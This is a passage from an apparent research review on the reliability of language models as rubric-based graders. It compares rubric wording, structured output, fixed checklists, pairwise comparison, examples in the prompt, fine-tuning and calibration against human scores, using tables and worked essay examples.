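| Replies to harmful requests | 11.9 | 45.4 | – | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers about biology techniques | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | – | 21.5 |
| Logs of agents ordering DNA | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | – | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four. On the biology answers, the list of items did better because it helped the three smaller models, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric.

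Dev and colleagues emphasise that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. But the comparison is with weaker graders that received the same rubric, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better model. The evidence for simple presentation comes from comparing the columns above, and on the essays the single rubric and metaprompting differ too little to matter.

The single rubric had an advantage because the experts had scored the work with it. Any rewrite risked moving the grader away from the standard they had used. Decomposition and optimisation also relied on practice answers that one model had written and another had scored, and Dev and colleagues suspect that those methods fitted the quirks of the practice data.

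Some of the failures look like faults in particular prompts. With metaprompting, four of the five models had errors between 43.6% and 43.7% on the replies to harmful requests. With optimisation, four had the same error, 18.8%, on the agent logs. Different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the rewritten prompts may have pushed them all towards the same wrong scores. A more careful rewrite might have done better.

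"Simple" also refers to the method here, not the length of the rubric, since the single rubric for the essays describes every level from 1 to 6.

### When does more detail help?

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) compared how four small or older models scored English learners' essays using a full rubric, a simplified one, or none. Three of the models were about as accurate with the simplified rubric as with the full one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got worse with more detail.

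*RubricRAG* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its graders were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had human-written rubrics specific to each question than when they had coarser rubrics or none.

The likely explanation is that the rubrics added different kinds of detail. A general essay rubric mostly describes qualities such as organisation and grammar, which a model already associates with good essays. A question-specific rubric contains information the grader may lack, such as the facts an answer must include. Lin's experiment with exam questions fits this, since removing the official answer hurt reliability much more than removing the criteria. In the seasons rubric, a note that pupils must rule out distance would probably help the grader much more than a paragraph about good scientific writing.

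Detail can also do harm if it adds requirements. *ResearchRubrics* compares two ways of expanding its criteria. In one, the criteria include a few short examples of what would count, such as the name of a relevant policy. In the other, a language model rewrites each criterion with more qualifications and examples. The table gives macro-F1 against human verdicts on reports from three systems, using two labels.

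| Reports by | No examples | Short examples | Short examples, then expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Short examples helped a little. Having a model expand the criteria removed most of the grader's usefulness, since random guessing would score about 0.5. The paper suggests that the expanded text shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis, but it does not test this. Similarly, when Opus revised human-written checks in Asgari and colleagues' study, it added requirements that correct reports did not meet. For example, a model might expand "mentions that Earth's axis has a tilt" into "explains that Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.5 degrees relative to its orbit". This sounds more precise, but a pupil who mentions only the tilt would lose the point.

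### Rewriting the clauses that graders dispute

A teacher might not know which parts of a rubric are ambiguous. To find them, the teacher can have several models grade the same work and look for criteria on which the models disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting those criteria improves grading.

They used three sets of work with human scores: news summaries, chatbot replies from HealthBench, and replies in conversations about facts. The graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps:

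1. Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split each rubric into small clauses. HealthBench's official criteria stayed as they were.
2. All five graders judged a practice set of work on every clause.
3. A program picked the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five for each quality and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrote each of those clauses once, after reading the disputed cases and the graders' reasons. Where the practice set had clear examples that all five graders passed or failed, the program attached up to two pairs of them.

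The editor never received any human scores. The graders then scored a separate set of work with the original and rewritten rubrics.

Any rewrite that adds examples might make graders agree more, even if the original clauses were already clear. So Han and Kim included a random-clause control, in which the editor followed the same instructions but rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those not identified as disputed. If both rewrites had raised agreement equally, identifying the disputed clauses would have had no benefit.

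The table gives the changes with 95% confidence intervals. Agreement among graders is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with humans is measured differently for each set, so those changes aren't comparable between rows.

| Work | Agreement among graders, compared with original | Agreement among graders, compared with random-clause control | Agreement with humans, compared with original |
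|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench replies | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Replies in chats about facts | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses made the graders agree more with each other, while rewriting random clauses had little effect. So by looking at disagreement, the editor had found clauses that the graders interpreted differently. The graders' agreement with the experts did not detectably change, though the interval allows for a small gain or loss.

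The other two sets showed no clear improvement of either kind. The apparent fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the table. The edits were also unlikely to have much effect on that set, because they changed only 5 of 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the replies.

Rewording an ambiguous criterion can make graders agree more without making them more accurate, because the editor has to choose one reading and may choose the wrong one. Suppose the teachers expect a clear answer to use the word "hemisphere", but the editor doesn't know this and rewrites the criterion to accept everyday words. All the graders now give 2 for clarity to a pupil who used everyday words, when the teachers would give a lower score.

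Scores from the random-clause control were slightly closer to human scores than those from the targeted rewrite on all three sets, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human scores or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

They also had Opus rewrite the whole rubric once without information about disagreements. This changed agreement with humans by less than 0.01 on every set. They told Opus not to add requirements, which may be why the rewrite did not cause the damage reported in *ResearchRubrics*.

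### Paraphrases

Wording can also change a score without making the rubric any clearer. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that testing for this is the opposite of testing with Bagaria and colleagues' reversed criteria, because the meaning stays the same and the verdict should too.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran such a test on 25 graders with 880 items. Each grader judged an item under two wordings of the same instruction, and also judged it again with identical wording. The cost of rewording is

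$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}$$

where $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share of items with the same verdict under both wordings, and $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is the share with the same verdict when the wording doesn't change. Claude Haiku, for example, gave a summary the same coherence score 79.2% of the time after rewording and 99.8% of the time on a repeat, so rewording cost 20.6 percentage points.

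Rewording lowered a grader's agreement with itself by an average of 18.1 points when it rated coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 when it judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 when it judged which of two answers people preferred, and 3.4 when it judged which of two passages was more relevant. These averages exclude results where a grader already agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because its agreement had less room to fall. Only the drops for coherence and truth were clearly above the 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Some recent models had much smaller drops on coherence, including Gemini 3.7 Flash at 6.2 points and Kimi K3 at 7.2, but Claude Opus 4.7 dropped 18.0.

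A grader rating coherence has to decide how good a 4 must be, and small changes in wording may be enough to shift that decision. Wording should matter less when the grader has a definite standard. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' test with official answers, rewording the rubric changed about as many verdicts as rerunning the original.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with five wordings of each instruction. Agreement between runs of an identical prompt was 0.89, measured with a version of kappa for several raters. Agreement between wordings averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, though the paper also gives a figure of 0.24. Among people who received the same five wordings, agreement was 0.80.

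Yet the choice of wording hardly affected how well the scores correlated with human scores. On three datasets, the correlation was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the standard one, and no wording was best on all three. The changes to individual scores largely cancel out over many pieces of work, but they are a serious problem for a pupil whose grade depends on a single score.

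Averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the correlation with human scores to about 0.54, from between 0.42 and 0.49. Subasic and colleagues did not compare this with averaging five runs of one wording, so the gain may come partly from repeated scoring.

Anyone who edits a rubric should allow for these arbitrary effects. If a teacher tries ten versions of the clarity criterion on 20 essays and keeps the one that agrees best with the human scores, that version may have done best by chance. A fairer test would use new essays and compare the edited rubric with a few paraphrases of the original, to see whether the edit improves agreement more than a change that keeps the meaning.

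### Errors that remain after a rewrite

Better wording can resolve an ambiguity or supply missing context if someone knows what the rubric should say, but it can't supply a shared standard when raters don't have one. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following data, GPT-4o's agreement with the average human score was 0.79 on answers where all three raters agreed, 0.56 where two agreed and 0.22 where none did. A more precise rubric might help future raters agree, but a grader can't use it to determine which of three conflicting scores is right.

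There is also no good evidence that better wording fixes severity or score compression. Most of these studies use measures of agreement that are largely unaffected by either. RAND's error measure does reflect both, but rubrics with more precisely defined levels did not reduce that error on the essays.

Clearer clauses did not consistently reduce random variation in scores either. When Han and Kim had each model score the same summaries three times, the rewrite lowered the share of score pairs that differed from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna and from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini. It raised the share from 8.6% to 11.3% for Opus and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Sonnet.

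Graders also break rules that are already explicit. Much of GPT-4o's error with swapped reference answers remained after the instructions were made firmer, and the essay graders in Jadhav and colleagues' study penalised informal language despite an instruction not to. One HealthBench criterion requires graders to mark a reply "not met" if it asks the user for more information. When Han and Kim checked their graders before the main experiment, Haiku judged a reply that consisted only of such a question. It correctly explained that the reply should fail, but gave the verdict "met".

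## What do structured output and a changed grading procedure fix?

Other remedies leave the rubric alone and change how the grader answers or which steps it goes through. The simplest is a form with one field per criterion, usually in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For the pupil's answer about the seasons, the completed form should be:

```
{"tilt": "met", "sunlight": "met", "distance": "not met", "clarity": 2}
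```

### How constrained decoding fills in a form

A model that only has instructions to use this form may skip a field, invent a verdict such as "partly met", or add a paragraph that the program can't read. Constrained decoding prevents this while the model writes. Before each token, the model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A program then sets the probability of every token that would break the form to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule as

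$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t})=\begin{cases}P(s_t \mid s_{<t})/Z_t & \text{if } s_t \text{ is allowed}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The table shows the main steps, treating each piece of the form as one token, although real tokens are often smaller.

| Text so far | Allowed next | Does the model have a choice? |
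|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{"tilt":` | No |
| `{"tilt":` | `"met"` or `"not met"` | Yes |
| `{"tilt": "met"` | `, "sunlight":` | No |
| … `"distance":` | `"met"` or `"not met"` | Yes |
| … `"clarity":` | `0`, `1` or `2` | Yes |
| … `"clarity": 2` | `}` | No |

The model can't generate the closing bracket until it has filled in the clarity score, so it can't finish without giving all four verdicts. The form is incomplete only if the output reaches its length limit first.

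The rule can also hide uncertainty. Suppose that at the distance field the model gives "not met" a probability of 50%, "met" 30%, and a remark that distance wasn't part of the question 20%. The rule doesn't allow the remark, so "not met" rises to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% and "met" to 37.5%. The teacher sees a verdict with no sign of the remark. Nagl therefore recommends separate values for "not met", "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed", even when the criterion is binary.

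Constrained decoding solves the problem of unreadable output. Ayyagari adopted an enforced format after free-text verdicts caused parsing errors, and recommends it for all research on graders. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a grader scored responses from 0 to 100. The grader wrote its scores one digit at a time, so reading them from next-token probabilities would have turned an 85 into an 8. Every response would then have failed the threshold without an error message. The enforced format avoided this, though the grader returned only round numbers.

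### Valid forms with wrong verdicts

Suppose the grader lowers the pupil's clarity score because of the missing apostrophes. The form now ends with `"clarity": 1`. It is complete and valid, but the total is one point too low, and nothing in the output shows that the grader judged punctuation instead of clarity. A grader that never looked for distance in the answer still has to fill in the distance field. Constrained decoding guarantees that the model gives a verdict on every criterion, but not that it checked the pupil's answer first.

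When models extract facts from documents and recordings, their output can have the required form but contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced output that passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the form for three models on 115 audio items changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) uses the phrase "wrong answer, valid schema" for output that matches the schema, the formal description of the required form, but gives a wrong answer.

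### Do format limits harm judgment?

A form might also make the verdicts worse if keeping to it interferes with the model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to make this case in detail. The models it tested did worse on mathematics and logic puzzles when they had to answer in a set format, and stricter formats generally lowered performance more. But on classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, the models often did at least as well with strict formats as with free text.

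In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, which makes structured output software, replied that the comparison was unfair. He points out that one of the prompts for the JSON condition told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. With better prompts, the same Llama model scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three puzzles. The largest gain, from 73% to 77%, is only six of 150 questions, so the results are stronger evidence that structure doesn't cause a large loss than that it helps. A later blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), accepts the criticism of Tam and colleagues but still argues that structured output can hurt performance.

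In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six models with downloadable weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. For one of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, accuracy still collapsed when the software enforced XML, because the model wrote placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of an answer. Its results with enforced JSON were close to normal.

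The size of the form seems to matter too. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems and a long JSON form with fields for their understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan used a second prompt to request the same information in ordinary prose.

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed JSON form |
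|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's large loss was mostly due to its output hitting the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when the limit was four times as high. In *The Format Tax*, the same Haiku model lost nothing on mathematics, but its form had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. A grading form that asks a small model for a quotation, a reason and a confidence level on each of 40 criteria is closer to Fan's form than to that one.

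Nguyen and colleagues argue that enforcement itself does no harm under two conditions. If the model has finished reasoning and the form allows the right answer, the probability of that answer becomes

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}\ge P(Y^*)$$

where $Y^*$ is the right answer and $Z^*$, which is at most 1, is the product of the $Z_t$ values along it. This is what happened to "not met" in the distance example. The second condition fails if the right verdict is "not applicable" and the form has no such value. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes inside the form.

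In tests on eleven small and medium-sized models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt stayed the same. *The Format Tax* found a 1.6-point loss, but the two studies treat unreadable output differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer as wrong if the program can't extract it, while *The Format Tax* searched the text for the answer. Some of the gain that Nguyen and colleagues found therefore comes from answers being easier to extract rather than from better judgment.

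Almost all of this evidence comes from puzzles and exam questions. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) is closer to grading, because its models rated news summaries from 1 to 5. A method that separates the judgment from the formatting had the highest average correlation with human scores, but the Qwen models already followed the requested format more than 99.7% of the time without enforcement. Checking a criterion such as "mentions that Earth's axis has a tilt" resembles a classification task, so a short form is unlikely to do harm, but checking a mathematical proof needs the kind of reasoning that suffered in the other tests.

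### Should the explanation come before the score?

A model writes from left to right and can't go back to change a field. If it first writes "met" as the verdict on distance and then explains that the pupil never mentions distance, the verdict stays "met". If the explanation comes first, the verdict can at least depend on it.

The results on puzzles support putting the reasoning before the answer. Tam and colleagues found that on one of their tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer first in every response, so the reasoning couldn't help. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini in a mode that sends the answer straight into a program's input fields. In practice, models in this mode wrote no reasoning before answering, and accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

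The model can reason outside the form. In *The Format Tax*, models first answered freely and then copied the result into the form in a second request. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both steps in one request. It lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforces the form. A model with a built-in reasoning stage also reasons before it starts the form, so the order of the fields probably matters less.

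A model that writes its explanation first can still give a verdict that contradicts it, as Haiku did when it graded a HealthBench reply "met". Its reasoning can also stray from the rubric, as GPT-4o's did when it objected to swapped reference answers.

### A fixed checklist with quoted evidence

Hong and colleagues changed the whole procedure. Their system, RULERS, works in three stages:

1. A model converts the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped by quality, with rules about what evidence each item needs. The program saves this version and uses it unchanged for every piece of work.
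2. The grader gives each item a 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes supporting passages, which a program looks up in the text.
3. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored works turns the results into a final score.

For each quality, the program adds up the points, divides the total by the maximum possible, and converts the result to the rubric's scale. If five items about organisation get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the result is 6/10, which becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For one school essay urging readers to join a relief programme, the grader gave a 2 for a clear position and quoted the sentence stating it, misspellings included. The four qualities got 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final score was 4, the same as the human score.

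Hong and colleagues tested which stage helped by removing parts one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table shows QWK with human scores. In the last two rows, the grader reads the original rubric and gives one overall score, first without and then with the stage 3 procedure applied to that score.

| Version | School essays | Summaries | Learners' essays | Sentences written from data |
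|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Rubric not fixed | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| No quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| No matching to the spread of human scores | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| One overall score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| One overall score, mapped to human scores | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Removing the matching hurt results the most, or tied for the most, on all four sets. But most of the differences between the first four rows are small compared with their standard errors, and only the drop from 0.61 to 0.50 is clearly larger. The version without matching still kept the rest of the fitted formula, so none of the ablations shows how well the checklist works without human scores.

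The last two rows are more informative. Mapping the single score to human scores produced about a third of RULERS's total gain on the two essay sets and just over half on the other two. Hong and colleagues attribute the rest to the fixed checklist and the evidence. However, their worked example shows that the formula also uses the essay's length, which the single-score mapping did not. Raters' scores on school essays can correlate strongly with length, so some of the remaining gain may come from length rather than better use of the rubric. If the rubric doesn't mention length, the formula has added a substituted criterion. Adding length to the single-score mapping would show how much it contributes to the gain.

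Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the rubric and paraphrased it. RULERS's agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable, while methods that relied more directly on the original wording tended to shift more. RULERS's advantage was smaller where the rubric was short and simple. Individual essays' scores may still have changed, since the tests of paraphrased prompts showed that this can happen while agreement over a whole set stays stable.

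Using one fixed checklist means that every pupil in a class is graded on the same items, but any mistake in the checklist is also repeated for every pupil. When GPT-4o converted each rubric into a checklist three times, it added almost no unsupported items, though the kinds of evidence it required varied considerably on some sets. A vague rubric can also produce a vague checklist. Hong and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models. With the Llama models, RULERS was not the best method on the summaries.

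### What can code check?

Some parts of grading don't need a language model. A program can add up points, convert the total to a grade, count words and check that sections are in the required order. It does these things the same way every time, whereas GPT-4o passed many texts that broke simple counting rules.

Code is less useful when a criterion depends on meaning. A program could check the tilt criterion by searching for the word "tilt", but it would accept "Earth has no tilt" and reject "Earth leans to one side". The teacher could add more words to the search, but pupils will find other ways to express the idea.

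As a compromise, the model can quote a passage and a program can check that it exists. Nagl separates three questions: whether the passage is in the answer, whether it means what the grader takes it to mean, and whether it deserves the points. The program answers only the first. If a pupil writes "Some people think summer comes from being nearer the Sun, and they are right", a grader could quote the first half as evidence that the pupil rules out distance. The quotation would pass the check, even though the pupil accepts the distance explanation. The check also doesn't help with omissions, because an answer that never mentions distance contains no passage to quote.

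A failed quotation check is a fault in the grading system, so Nagl argues that it should lead to another run or a human decision, never to a deduction. Otherwise a pupil could lose the tilt point because the grader silently corrected a spelling mistake in the quotation.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A more radical change is to ask which of two answers is better instead of scoring each one separately. Many such comparisons can produce a ranking. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one lawyers then scored answers against expert-written rubrics for some tasks and compared them in pairs for others.

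| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Intended better answer comes out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The first row makes the gap look larger than it is for a single judgment. It combines many lawyers' judgments on each task, which removes much of the random variation. With only three quality levels per task, swapping two neighbouring levels also lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Individual pairwise choices still went against the intended order a third of the time.

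Yang and colleagues also tested eight language models, and all of them picked the intended better answer more often when comparing pairs of answers than when scoring with the rubric. GPT-5.4's ranking correlated with the lawyers' ranking at 0.375 when both compared pairs and at 0.200 when both used the rubric. The second figure is hard to interpret because the lawyers' rubric scores barely matched the intended order.

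Using the intended order as the measure of quality also favours overall comparisons, because the instructions varied depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance all at once. The rubrics award points for particular content, and about three quarters of comparisons on single criteria were ties. An answer written to be "excellent" may be deeper and clearer without containing more of the required points. The better answers were also usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 comparisons, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This isn't necessarily bias, since longer legal work can be better, but it weakens the case that pairwise choices reflect quality that rubrics miss.

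Nagl mainly objects that a ranking gives no reasons and no absolute standard. If the pupil's answer beats those of 20 classmates, the pupil still doesn't learn that the distance point is missing. The same answer would rank lower in a stronger class, and if nobody in the class mentions distance, the omission doesn't affect anyone's rank. Examiners who have to justify a pass or fail can't rely on a ranking alone, though a ranking may be enough for choosing between two chatbots.

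A grader can also combine the rubric with the comparison by reading the criteria before choosing between two answers. In a study of American law exams that Nagl cites, this did no better than scoring each answer with the professor's rubric. Comparing each answer with a few that already have agreed marks would supply the missing standard, but Nagl says this kind of comparison, with a reason given for each criterion, is untested.

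## What do graded examples and calibration on human scores fix?

A teacher who has marked 30 of the seasons answers by hand can include some of them in the prompt as examples. A program can use the teacher's marks to calibrate the grader's other scores. The teacher can also train a model further on the marked answers.

| Use of the human scores | What changes | Human-scored works in the studies below |
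|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The text of each request | 1 to 12 |
| Calibration | The score, after the model has given it | 20 to 1,500 |
| Further training | The model's weights | 45 to about 3,900 |

Examples and training can change how a model judges an answer, while calibration only adjusts the score after the model has judged it.

### Examples in the prompt

Scored examples can show what a rubric's adjectives leave open, such as how good an essay has to be to get a 4. *Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 450 American school essays, scored from 1 to 6, first with only the official rubric and then with 12 scored essays added, two for each level. With the examples, agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), rose from 0.566 to 0.717, and exact matches rose from 49% to 54%.

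| Human score | Essays | Exact matches, rubric only | Exact matches, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 120 | 67 | 66 |
| 3 | 168 | 97 | 91 |
| 4 | 103 | 44 | 63 |
| 5 | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the gain came from essays that raters had scored 4. The examples seem to have made the model more likely to give higher scores, but it still misscored 18 of the 26 essays that raters had scored 5, often giving them a 3 or 4.

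Other studies found much smaller benefits. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) gave models one example for each possible label, chosen because the human raters agreed on it, but the models' agreement with humans barely improved on most tasks. Worked examples also did little to make GPT-4o follow swapped reference answers. Idowu and Almasoud's essays may have been a favourable case, because the model mainly needed to learn where each level starts, and 12 essays can show that.

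More examples help only up to a point. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) used two biology questions, about smoking and anaemia, with a rubric of ten binary criteria. The prompt for each criterion included between 2 and 10 example answers, half of which met the criterion. The table shows how many of a model's ten verdicts differed from an expert's, averaged over the eleven possible total scores.

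| Grader | Smoking | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2 examples | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o, 4 examples | 1.50 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4o, 6 examples | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2, 10 examples | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 examples | 0.91 | 3.86 |
| Small model trained on 669 students' answers | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Second human expert | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The remaining errors were mostly on partly correct answers. With ten examples, GPT-4o got almost every verdict right on answers that met all ten criteria, but got between 2.2 and 2.8 verdicts wrong on answers that met four to seven. The second expert had no such trouble with the partly correct answers, so they aren't inherently ambiguous. Claude was the best of the prompted models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question, although the two share a rubric, which shows the risk of testing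 a prompt on only one question. The prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage.

The choice and order of examples can also bias the scores. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, found that GPT-3.5 scored essays higher when the last example was a good essay and lower when it was a poor one. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4, and one version of GPT-4 agreed best with raters when it had no examples. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a way to keep the examples balanced. Among the marked essays at each possible score, a program picks the one most similar to the new essay. Picking the most similar essays regardless of score could fill the prompt with essays that all have the same score.

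### Training on graded work

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues) compared examples with training on the same task. The graders reviewed feedback that AI tutors had written on computer science assignments. The rubric scored six content qualities, such as specificity and tone, from 0 to 2, and had yes-or-no items on teaching value and false claims. The table shows agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

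| Grader | Content quality | Teaching value | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, rubric only | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 100 labelled pieces | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 45 pieces with explanations | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Human coders, average | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

On content quality, GPT-4.1's agreement was no better than chance with or without examples, and the three other models in the study did little better. Training on 100 labelled pieces helped considerably, but GPT-4.1 still scored well below the human coders. The human figures come from a separate set of only 16 pieces, so the comparison is rough.

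Training on explanations seems to have failed completely on content quality. The accuracy, kappa and F1 score are exactly what a grader would get by always giving the same score. But this training set was less than half the size, and the coders mostly wrote explanations for difficult cases, so the result doesn't prove that explanations are harmful.

Training can work very well with more data. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) trained five small open models on about 3,900 examples from two computer science exams that two people had graded in full. On new students' answers, every model's marks were at least as close to the human marks as the two people's marks were to each other. Training on one exam also improved grading on the other. Telling a model to be strict raised its average error by as much as 20 marks before training, but made hardly any difference afterwards.

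Few teachers have thousands of graded answers to one exam. A model trained on graded answers also learns whatever standard the marks reflect, including conventions that aren't in the rubric.

### Score compression in 22 models

Calibration needs fewer human scores and no access to the model's weights. Rangel and Davalos tested it on their 1,000 school essays, which come from the same collection that Idowu and Almasoud used. Their 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had graded the essays without examples.

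The models strongly compressed the scale, with 97% of their scores at 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that raters scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that raters scored 1. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, and the median was 0.481. The QWK between two human raters on this collection is 0.745.

Bigger and newer models weren't reliably better. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.578, statistically tied with GLM-5.2, although it has 1/24 as many parameters. The newer GLM-5.3 scored only 0.499. Combining models didn't help either. The median score of the best three models reached 0.594.

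Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits this kind of grading, but their results for four proprietary models cast some doubt on that. On the first 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734 without calibration, while the best open-weight model reached 0.610. The strongest models may need much less correction, though with so few essays the uncertainty is large (0.59 to 0.85 for Fable).

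### A calibration worked through

The calibration first gives each essay a continuous score:

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\bar m+\beta_2\ell$$

$\bar m$ is the average score from the three best models, and $\ell$ is the natural logarithm of the essay's length in words. A program fits the three $\beta$ values to a set of human-scored essays. It then sets five cut-points that divide $s$ into six bands, one for each level. The cut-points start where each band contains the same share of essays as the raters placed at that level. The program then moves them one at a time to raise QWK.

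In one run with 100 human-scored essays, the formula was $s=-6.91+0.57\,\bar m+1.39\,\ell$, with cut-points at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. Take a 610-word essay that all three models scored 3. The logarithm of 610 is 6.41, so

$$s=-6.91+0.57\times 3+1.39\times 6.41\approx 3.71$$

The paper gives 3.68, presumably because it rounds the printed coefficients. Either value passes three cut-points, so the essay gets 1 + 3 = 4. The rater gave it a 5, so the correction moved the score in the right direction but left it one point too low.

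The three models' scores stay the same in this example, so only the length can have raised the essay above others that they scored 3. Solving the formula for length shows what any essay with three 3s would get:

| Length in words | Final score |
|---|---|
| Under about 160 | 1 |
| 160 to 260 | 2 |
| 260 to 500 | 3 |
| 500 to 800 | 4 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 5 |

### Does counting words make a better grader?

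These are the average results on the remaining essays after calibration with 100 human-scored ones. A large error is a difference of two or more points.

| Method | QWK | Human 5s and 6s that get a 5 or 6 | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best model, calibrated | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Three best models, calibrated | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Length alone, calibrated | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
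| Three best models and length | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

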